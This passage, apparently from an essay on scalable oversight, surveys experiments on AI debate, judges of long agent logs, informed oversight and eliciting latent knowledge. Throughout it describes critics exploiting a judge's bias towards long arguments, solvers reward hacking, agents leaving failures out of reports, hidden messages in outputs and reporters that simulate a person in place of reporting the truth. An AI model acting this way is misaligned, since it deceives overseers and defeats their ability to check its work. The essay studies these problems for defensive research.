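A verified quotation proves only that the words are in the text. One of Kenton and colleagues' debates was about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both debaters relied on the article's statement that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. One argued that this made the cystic duct part of the common bile duct, and therefore the same thing. The program marked this debater's quotation as unverified, but only because some words had been cut from the middle. An exact quotation would have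 passed the check without making the argument any stronger. To reject the argument, the judge had to understand that a duct formed from two others isn't the same as either of them.

A debate about the database migration could go wrong in the same way. One model could quote a warning about a uniqueness constraint, and a program could confirm that the log contains it. The salesperson would see the crucial line, but if the other model said such warnings are routine, he would not be able to tell which model was right.

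### With and without a hidden source

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on both kinds of gap in 2024. In three of their nine tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In five others, everyone saw only a question and two possible answers, and in the last, everyone also saw an image. The debaters were instances of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were four models of different strengths. In the hidden-article tasks, each judge also answered the questions with access to the full article, so this part of the study is close to the four-cell test.

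On those tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better with debate than when answering alone. But all four judges did best when they read the article themselves, so debate is a poor substitute for the document when a developer can show it to the judge.

The benefit mostly disappeared on the five text-only tasks with nothing hidden.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
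| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself, so it had no competence gap to close. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro offer the fairest test, because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow a debate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the benefit for such judges is small or non-existent. Debate also made no significant difference on the questions with images.

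#### One set of questions in two versions

GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, appeared in both groups. In the first version, the debaters and the judge saw the same question. In the second, the debaters also had an expert's explanation of the correct answer, which they could quote to the judge. The science was equally hard for the judge in both versions, but the explanation let debaters in the second version back up their claims with a source the judge had reason to trust.

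Debate helped most judges on the hidden-article tasks, which test the access gap. Several attempts to use debate to bridge the competence gap have failed. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* calls the lack of positive results from Kenton's team on closed-book tasks such as GPQA "a little bit disappointing". *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, a write-up of a smaller project, also reports that debate failed on GPQA when the researchers only prompted the models.

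The comparison is partly confounded because the explanation also gave the debaters the answer. Without it, the honest debater may have been unable to tell the judge why its side was right.

#### Where judges went wrong

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, in which no article was hidden from the judge. Half were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those 12 the judge had made a logical error of its own. Often the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, so the judge chose the wrong answer despite having both the evidence and a correct explanation of it.

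The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit its side.

In Michael and colleagues' debates with a hidden story, the honest debater was more often at fault. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts, it had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. A better debater could fix that, but could help less when the judge has heard the right argument and can't recognise it.

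### Finding a fair comparison

The usual baselines are easier to beat than they sound. A judge who answers alone without the story has almost nothing to go on, so any relevant quotation is likely to help. In consultancy, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right exactly half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) observe in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

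Letting the model choose its own answer creates a different problem. In their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of maths questions. A judge who believed everything it said would have been more accurate than most judges of debates, without supervising anything. They therefore suggest measuring how much a model gains by being honest:

D = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

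Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the model's answer when the model argues for the truth, and p_false is the probability when it argues for a falsehood. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, D is about 0.29. A judge who always believes the model has a D of zero, however accurate the model is. In a small test with 100 school maths questions, where some of the debating models had a calculator and the judge had none, honesty had a larger advantage under debate than under any other method tried, while consultancy did worse than having the judge decide without help.

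Kenton and colleagues studied the same problem by separating cases where a model chose the right answer from cases where it chose the wrong one. A consultant that chose its own answer was right on 84% of the text-only questions, but the judge found it equally convincing when it was wrong. With an opponent present, the judge caught many more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found similar results with model judges on claims about Covid and the climate. Consultancy helped the judges more than debate did when the consultant was right, but hurt them sharply when it was wrong. Debate's effect was steadier, especially for the weaker judge.

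### When the judge can see everything

A more recent experiment gives debate a better chance of closing a competence gap. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles where the solver must work out the rule that transforms one grid into another. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. A critic then says whether it agrees and argues its case, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem and the whole solution.

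No model has to defend an answer it assesses as wrong. In the baseline, the proposer argues for its own solution without a critic, so any difference in the judge's accuracy between the baseline and debate comes from adding the critic.

The researchers scored judges by *macro-F1*. For each kind of solution, correct or incorrect, they calculated

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the correct solutions, TP is the number the judge accepts, FN is the number it rejects, and FP is the number of incorrect solutions it accepts. For the incorrect solutions, the roles are reversed. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 70% but its macro-F1 is 0.41, because its F1 score for the incorrect solutions is zero.

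| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two changes are not. The size of the gains depends partly on prompt wording, since a simpler prompt cut the first gain to 7.3 points.

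In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This helps training because rewarding the model for a faulty answer does more harm than failing to reward it for a good one.

#### Two conditions

Elasky and colleagues think debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this. The judges also checked the solutions much less often once a critic was present, and tended to summarise the critic's view as if it were testimony.

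A larger gap in problem-solving ability did not guarantee a larger gain from debate. In the last pairing, the debater solved 65% of the problems on its own and the judge solved 52%, a gap of 13 points. The first pairing gained far more from debate, with a gap of only 8.5 points.

The explanation makes sense, because a critic could help the programmer who approved the median function that works only for odd-length lists. It could tell her to try a list of four numbers, and she could see the fault for herself. But she would need to run the test. If she treated the objection as just another opinion, she would learn only that the two models disagree.

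The researchers acknowledge that five pairings can't establish a general rule. In each pairing, the two conditions were either both present or both absent, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would have been enough. The pairings that met both conditions also had the most capable models, and greater capability might have helped in other ways.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a developer who only wants better verdicts can get most of the benefit by giving the evaluator a single critique instead of a full debate.

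#### Letting the debaters change their minds

Debate did worse in a later test. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used questions from GPQA and two other expert-level sets, focusing on cases where two strong models had given different answers and at least one was right. When each model had to defend its answer, weaker judges were right 49.2% of the time, about what they would have scored by picking one of the two at random. When the models worked together to find the source of their disagreement and could change their minds, the judges were right 62.1% of the time.

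Much of the improvement probably came from the models settling the question themselves, rather than from a better way of helping the judge. Suppose the models agree on the right answer in 60% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 25%, and disagree in 15%. A judge who understands none of their arguments can accept every agreement, flip a coin otherwise, and be right 67.5% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are reasoning honestly, and say both methods are vulnerable if the models aren't. Their result is useful to someone who trusts the models and wants better answers, but it doesn't show that a weak judge can catch a model trying to mislead her.

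### People judging without a source

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated subjects such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The debaters had no document that the judges lacked. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, people questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

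This is fairly weak evidence against the view that debate only transfers hidden evidence. In a debate, Claude can state many facts about aircraft that most people don't know. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed might learn that one crashed in 2000. The debate would then still be transferring information, but from the model's memory instead of from a story, and without a tool to verify it. By the definitions used here, a person who lacks such general knowledge has a competence gap. The experiment therefore suggests that debate can help with missing knowledge, but it doesn't test whether debate can help someone follow reasoning that is too difficult for them.

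The improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because many participants started with false beliefs, which pushed initial accuracy down to 41%. Merely confusing everyone into guessing would have raised it to 50%. With so few people, the final accuracy of 57.6% is not statistically distinguishable from guessing (the percentages fit 38 and then 53 right answers out of 92). The gain of 16 points is significant (p = 0.028), but some of it could come from people losing confidence in a false belief rather than recognizing the truth.

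Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues had groups vote and gave more weight to confident members, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting group members discuss the debate added nothing. Confidence alone was also informative, since 75% of people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right. A developer could train only on these confident verdicts, but would have to discard almost three quarters of all verdicts.

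The researchers also tested eight models as judges, without assigning them any starting beliefs. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%, but none of the others did. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, apparently because it abandoned correct answers when two much stronger models argued both sides equally well. Gemma 7B had also done worse with debate on Kenton and colleagues' visible tasks. Debate can make a judge less accurate if the judge can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

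### As the debaters get stronger

Supporters of debate hope that it will continue to work as models become more capable than their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this. They treated debate as a contest between the debaters and the judge, and gave each side a rating on the Elo scale used in chess. A judge with rating E_J beats debaters with rating E_D with probability

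1 / (1 + 10^((E_D − E_J)/400))

They then compared these ratings with each model's general capability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. More capable models were better judges but not noticeably better at defeating a judge, perhaps because each debater faced an equally strong opponent.

The researchers also estimated how often oversight would succeed when the supervised model was 400 points more capable than its supervisor. In an ordinary contest, a player 400 points behind wins about one time in eleven. They estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, even if the developer could add intermediate steps in which each trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one. The estimates for three other oversight games were between 9.4% and 13.5%.

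Debate's score is four or five times as high as the others, but the scores are not directly comparable because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. At a 400-point gap, a judge using debate does barely better than chance. These figures extend trends from models that are now old, so the gap at which debate stops helping may be different today.

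Other researchers have tested what happens when the debaters improve and the judge stays the same. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, whereas more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. Debate benefited because persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker effect for debate. Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts when the article was hidden from the judge, but made much less difference when the judge could see everything.

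One would expect this if much of a debater's skill lies in finding the right evidence. A stronger debater can pick a better passage from a story the judge hasn't read. When the judge already has all the evidence, the debater has to help her understand it, and there is less sign that stronger debaters are better at that.

### Training models to debate

All of these experiments used people or existing models as debaters and measured how well the judge did. This is a serious limitation, because the original proposal was to train models on the judge's verdicts. The theoretical guarantees for debate apply only to models trained until neither side can improve its strategy. A prompted model may miss both the best honest argument and the best trick. Companies have also trained existing models to be honest, which could handicap the debater who has to lie.

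Training could therefore make debate better or worse than the tests suggest. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an early positive result from work led by Samuel Arnesen, in which models trained by debating copies of themselves, again using QuALITY. Judges became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger, which did not happen with the other methods tested.

#### A maths experiment

The most informative results so far come from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a model's verdicts as the reward. *Reward hacking* means learning to exploit errors in those verdicts, as Wen and colleagues' programming model did when it learned to pass easy tests.

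The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training. It saw each problem and the full written solution but not the solver's private reasoning, so it was limited mainly by competence. In ordinary training, the judge read the solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the model wrote a critique before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If a share r of the votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r.

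Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge also became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the solver kept most of its accuracy.

| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

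Debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of the correct answers, since (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45. The gain is only two points, but it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so she can't stop training at the right moment.

Slower learning could account for some of the delay in reward hacking under debate. The researchers reduced the learning rate for debate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver.

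A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but the researchers could compensate by letting the solver rebut the critique. Rebuttals had made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' tests, which involved no training. They may matter more when a critic is being trained to win, because they let the solver expose false objections. When the researchers prompted the model to misbehave, training still raised its accuracy, and raised it more with debate than without.

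#### Critics that learn to cheat

Debate didn't work in early runs because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The critic learned to write longer and longer critiques, and soon it won almost every time. The researchers solved this by penalising critiques that went over a word limit, and limits of up to 150 words were effective. They think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

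The 150-word limit protects the judge from a dishonest critic, but it also restricts an honest one. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, and a judge with a large competence gap may need a long explanation.

Similar work by Wells and colleagues in 2026 was less encouraging. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues' solver became more accurate, but that the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections. The two teams used different models, and Wells and colleagues' problems were easier, so it isn't clear why their results differed. Gould and colleagues, also in 2026, imitated training by generating many critiques and choosing the most successful. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic this way improved it little further.

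A developer could also train the judge. In the experiments with GPT-3.5 judges and GPT-4o debaters, none of the debaters helped an ordinary GPT-3.5 judge do better than it did without a debate. The judge benefited only after the researchers trained it on debates. This supports a 2024 suggestion by Kenton and colleagues that model judges do badly partly because they have been trained to answer questions but not to judge debates. But the training failed when the researchers used debaters with a wide range of skill, possibly because the judge learned to ignore the debaters.

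Training a judge and checking whether a critic's objections are true both normally require debates with known answers. Without those answers, it is still easy to notice a critic that wins almost every debate, but it would be much harder to catch one that wins only a little more often than it should.

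## When closing one gap opens the other

The engineer can compare two record counts in a minute. But suppose the migration had taken the agent two days and had also reformatted every field. The log might then be 200,000 tokens long, or about 150,000 words, and would take her ten hours to read. The company could close her access gap by giving her the whole log, but she still wouldn't know whether to approve the work.

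*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) notes that agents on the hardest benchmarks can produce logs of this size, with hundreds of thousands of tokens in a single run. Models that accept longer inputs don't necessarily analyse such logs better, so a judge has to search for the relevant evidence.

### Judging longer records

On simple runs, the steps may be all that a judge lacks. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each. A fairly small model judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. On four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. That looks like partial success, but the judge was reading exactly the same text as in the clean runs, so it flagged those equally often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting

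paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the clean runs they came from

which was zero here. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 clean runs.

Judges do worse as runs get longer. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models labelled the individual steps of agents' runs. On the longest quarter of runs, their accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower on individual steps and 10.8 to 21.7 points lower at finding the first mistake. A version of Gemini that reasons before answering lost relatively little accuracy.

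A first mistake that comes later would be harder to locate even if a judge read every step equally carefully, because the judge must also recognize that every earlier step is correct. A judge that labels each step correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, will locate a first mistake at step 10 about 74% of the time, and one at step 40 about 30% of the time.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, also found that judges' accuracy dropped sharply on long runs. When two people each chose the better of two runs, their agreement followed a similar pattern. Kappa was 0.81 for tasks where the available tools didn't help, which tended to be short, and 0.71 for complex planning tasks, which tended to be longer. Planning is also harder to judge for other reasons, so length may explain only part of the difference.

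In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested whether letting the judge search helps. They used recordings of people working on computers, with a median length of 121 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the recordings within a pair produced competent work that didn't match its instruction. In one 115-step example, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon, then recoloured and exported it as requested.

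The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on matched and swapped recordings, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Receives the whole record at once | Searches the record with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 a lot and made Qwen worse, as we would expect if searching is itself a skill. But the two set-ups also differed in other ways, so the choice of what to read may not fully explain the result. The scores are low partly because the researchers selected recordings that three other models often misjudged. On the easier recordings, GPT-5.5 reached 92.6% with tools.

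Human review was also slow. Reviewers spent 212.5 hours checking 850 swapped recordings, an average of 15 minutes each for recordings that lasted roughly 12. They also discarded 327 of the 850 recordings that came with the right instruction, because they could not resolve their doubts about them. Lù and colleagues did not measure how often independent reviewers agreed, so nobody knows how many of the discarded recordings were fine.

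### Summaries

Few companies will pay for ten hours of reading per task, so the engineer will probably get a summary. A summary such as "import finished, with some routine warnings" hides the error messages from the engineer as effectively as if the agent had suppressed them, even though the full log still exists.

If the agent writes the summary and the company trains it on her ratings, it has the same incentive to leave out failures as the agent in the CUDA example. A separate summariser doesn't have that incentive unless the company trains it on her approval too. But it has to recognise which of the 4,000 warnings matter, so the competence gap may have moved from the evaluator to the summariser. The safeguard that Im tested was cruder. It cut each message at a fixed length and lost the order's status.

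Whether a summary is good also depends on the question it has to answer, since comparing the two record counts reveals missing records but not swapped phone numbers. Links from each sentence to the relevant log lines would let the engineer confirm the summary's claims but wouldn't help her find omissions.

She could read a random sample of logs in full and count how many summaries left out something important. At ten hours per log, a sample of twenty would take her 200 hours. Searching the logs would be quicker, but she would have to know what to look for.

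### What skill can replace

A skilled evaluator can often work out what she hasn't seen. Astronomers inferred the existence and position of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. When Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope in 1846, it was about one degree from the calculated position. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use Galle's telescope as an example of gaining access to a hidden fact. The earlier calculation is an equally good example of inferring a hidden fact without access to it.

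An engineer can reason in a similar way about a missing record count. Suppose 30% of migrations are faulty, and that agents leave the counts out of 80% of their reports on faulty migrations but only 20% of their reports on flawless ones. If she knows this, a report without counts raises her estimate that the migration is faulty from 30% to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

A salesperson who doesn't know that good reports usually include counts would not notice anything odd. The engineer also knows to ask next for the two totals from the databases. She has to read two numbers instead of 200,000 tokens, so her skill greatly reduces the access she needs.

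This doesn't reduce the gap to zero. Without the counts, she knows only that reports like this one tend to come with faulty migrations, and if she rejected them, she would be rejecting good work 37% of the time. If agents omitted the counts equally often for good and faulty migrations, she could learn nothing from their absence. These rates can also change, because an agent trained on her ratings will learn to include counts, whether or not they are true. Someone who always knew the agent's current policy could adjust for this, but a developer in the middle of training rarely knows it.

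### Informed oversight

Even a very capable overseer may need the model's evidence. Paul Christiano, who co-proposed debate, called this difficulty the *informed oversight* problem. In his example, an overseer wants to train an AI to create original art but can't tell original work from plagiarism.

Suppose the work is a short story, and the overseer is a better writer than the model and has read more. The model copies its story from an issue of an obscure magazine that she has never seen. She can judge the plot and the prose better than the model can, but to rule out copying, she would have to compare the story with everything ever published, whereas the model only had to open one magazine. If someone showed her the magazine, she would spot the copying immediately.

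Besides being more able than the model, the overseer therefore has to know, or be able to find out, the particular facts it used. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) states this condition more formally. Let U(y) be the true value of an output y and B(y) the reward the overseer gives it. Using B(y) as the reward is safe if B(y) is an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to the model, which roughly means the model can't predict how the overseer will be wrong. An overseer can be more accurate than the model on almost every story and still fail this condition, because the model can predict that she will overrate the one it copied.

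Two of jessicat's other examples make the difficulty easier to see:

- **Sudoku.** The model fills in part of a puzzle, and its work is good if those numbers belong to some complete solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle herself, but her solution may differ from the model's, so she can't tell whether the model's numbers lead anywhere.
- **Cat pictures.** The model should produce pictures of cats that contain no secret messages. If the overseer can't detect such messages, she has to give the same score to pictures with and without them.

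A comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of the same article, distinguishes the Sudoku model from the cat pictures. The Sudoku model can prove that its work is good by showing the full solution, so an overseer can refuse to reward it until it does. There may be a short proof that a picture contains a message, but there is no short proof that it doesn't. Plagiarism is like the cat pictures, because one magazine can prove that a story is a copy but nothing comparable can prove that it is original. The model also has no reason to hand over the magazine.

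#### Paying for explanations and punishing rare discoveries

An obvious response is to add a bonus to the overseer's rating when the model gives an informative explanation. William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, identifies a problem with this when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose the overseer rates an original story 6, an undetected copy 10 and a detected copy 0, and a good explanation adds 2.

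| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes an original story and explains it | 8 |
| Copies a story and admits it | 2 |
| Copies a story and gives no explanation | 10 |

Raising the bonus above 4 would fix this case. But according to the comment on Arbital, a model that chooses both the action and the explanation will favour actions that give it a lot to explain.

In another proposal, Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, a small chance of catching the model is enough if the penalty is large. The overseer might compare each story with one publication picked at random from a million. If copying gains the model 4 points and the chance of discovery is one in a million, a penalty of about 4 million points removes the incentive to copy.

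This works only if the overseer can specify a set that is certain to contain the incriminating source, and if the model understands the penalty. The second condition is hard to meet with ordinary reinforcement learning, because a model that learns only from rewards it has received could copy hundreds of thousands of stories without ever encountering the penalty.

#### Showing the overseer how the model reached its answer

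The most direct proposal is to let the overseer see the model's reasoning as well as its output. If the model writes "I will adapt the story from this magazine" in its reasoning, that solves her problem. But a model can use information that it doesn't write down, so she may also need access to its internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce each word.

As jessicat notes, the overseer then has to understand something about how the model thinks. The overseer's skill as a writer doesn't help her find a copied story among billions of numbers. She now has access to everything the model used, but a competence gap has replaced the access gap.

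### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where the missing fact may be found only in the model's internal activity. A vault protects a diamond using a camera and many mechanical devices that only an AI can operate well. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, uses the camera's recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted footage people will approve of.

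Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge the footage instead. The footage shows a diamond on its pedestal whether a plan protects the diamond or lets a thief take it and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens, and no log from the camera distinguishes the two cases. But the model that predicts the footage could hardly have predicted it correctly without representing the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting such a model to report what it knows.

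More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend using them. But they don't want to rely on cameras alone, because the developer would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system.

#### Two reporters with the same score

Instead, the developer could add a *reporter*, a part that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" She trains it on simple cases where people are sure what happened, and hopes that it will also answer honestly in cases that they can't follow. Training could produce either of two reporters:

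- A **direct translator** finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as the answer.

When people can tell what happened, both reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward. When tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

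Mistakes in the training data make things worse. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 cases, the direct translator matches their labels 990 times, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000.

#### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work however the predictor represents the world. For each training strategy they proposed, they tried to construct a possible world in which it would produce a dishonest reporter, and they succeeded every time.

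| Proposal | Why it might help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person plans the tampering and labels the footage herself | Simulating an onlooker gives wrong answers when the trick fools onlookers | The reporter simulates a more thorough person, who would still miss a trick based on physics that nobody understands |
| AI assistants teach the labellers more about the world | The labellers recognise more tricks | Training the predictor may be a much cheaper way to acquire knowledge than anything that people can follow |
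| People adopt whichever model of the world predicts best | They know what the predictor knows | That model may have nothing that corresponds to a diamond |
| Penalise complicated reporters | A human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, translating its concepts is more complicated still |
| Penalise slow reporters | The translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Simulating a person may take less computation than translating |
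| Penalise inconsistent answers across related cases | A human simulator reports only the tampering that people can see | The reporter learns to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply |

The first three proposals are meant to close the labellers' competence gap, but people can learn only so much with reasonable resources. The contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, describes this as a gap between the understanding that training can build and the understanding that human inquiry can build with similar computing resources. The penalties are meant to favour the direct translator when its answers look no better than the simulator's. They are more promising, and the researchers could not rule out that some clever set of training cases would make honest translation the least penalised strategy.

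The Alignment Research Center, which had published this work, offered prizes for other ideas. In early results, it had assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. Its *ELK prize results* gives further counterexamples. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator doesn't need most of it. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among all the stories that a person would find consistent with the footage.

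#### Where the work stands

In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that the problem can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Five years later, Friedl and colleagues proved a result that supports the pessimistic side. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, an honest agent and one that simulates the evaluator behave identically throughout training. A training method based only on agents' performance can't distinguish between them, so it may produce the simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally is a simulator.

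The first part of the theorem shows what could happen, not how likely it is. Training might usually produce honest agents for reasons that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that favour one of two equally capable agents, such as the penalties in the table, or methods that inspect a model's internal activity. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, and they assume that the agent and the developers model the world using the same variables, which sets aside the possibility that the best model of the world has no diamond in it.

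Inspecting a model's internal activity works fairly well when researchers know the answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments in which probes recovered correct answers from the internal activity of "quirky" models that had given wrong ones. The paper proposes training a second persona within the model to report what the model knows. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced a probe that caught 86.7% of deceptive answers in a role-playing test, at a setting that flagged only 1% of ordinary answers. Probes don't always succeed, as Wen and colleagues found with their misleading programs.

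*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) identifies the main challenge as finding patterns that still work on questions people can't check. Its probes generalised reasonably well from limited supervision. But a probe trained on questions that people can answer faces the same ambiguity as the reporter. In every training example, the true answer is also what well-informed people believe, so the probe may have learned to detect either. Researchers can create artificial tests by withholding known answers from a weaker evaluator, but they can't score a probe on a question that nobody can answer.

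*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, tells the model how good each evaluator is, and then asks it for the verdict of an ideal evaluator. Nobody can provide real verdicts from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate from the judgements of imperfect evaluators. It might extrapolate to the truth, or to the beliefs of an extremely careful person who has still seen only the footage.

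### Does the distinction survive?

These cases suggest an objection to the two categories. Everything a competent person brings to a judgement is either information she acquired earlier or computation she can do now. The salesperson doesn't know, for example, that a warning means the program skipped a record. Someone could have taught him that last year, which would count as competence, or printed it at the top of the log, which would count as part of his view. He would make the same judgement either way. On this argument, evaluators only lack information or computation, and the two gaps differ only in how we classify what is missing.

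Work on latent knowledge gives this some support. Friedl and colleagues call a fact *latent* for someone who can't observe it directly, whatever the reason. Neptune was latent for astronomers without the right telescope. In another example, a drone sends its laser scanner readings to its operator. The AI and the operator receive the same readings, but only the AI can interpret them. The shapes of nearby objects are latent for both, but the AI can guess them much better. The theorem applies equally to both cases, so a developer who wants to know whether training could produce a dishonest agent doesn't need to know why the evaluator gets things wrong.

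One reply is to define an access gap as one that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation could not close. This definition is precise, but it classifies some cases oddly. Suppose the engineer receives the migration log in encrypted form. With unlimited computation, she could try every possible key until the text made sense, so by this definition she has a competence gap. But the practical way to close the gap is to give her the key rather than train her.

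A more useful test is to imagine giving a particular evaluator the missing evidence, in a form she can open, with only the time she actually has. She has an access gap if she would then judge correctly, and a competence gap if she would read the evidence and still be wrong. If she would run out of time, the problem is the length of the record. The answer can change with the person, the question and the deadline, so the categories describe an evaluator's situation rather than a permanent feature of the task.

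The distinction between competence gaps and access gaps is worth keeping because it predicts different results from the same change. Mohammadi's judge could not tell faulty runs from clean ones when it saw only the replies, but it made no mistakes on the same faults when it checked the steps. In Im's study, giving GPT-4.1-mini the missing policy did not stop it from approving forbidden changes. Before being given more evidence, both judges would have looked much the same to a developer, because both approved bad work. Someone who believed only in a general lack of "information plus computation" would have had no reason to expect more evidence to help only one of them.

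The vault is harder to classify. The developer can record all of the predictor's internal activity, so in one sense she has the evidence but lacks the skill to read it. If researchers built a reliable tool for reading it, she would have neither gap. An outside evaluator without permission to run that tool would then have an access gap.
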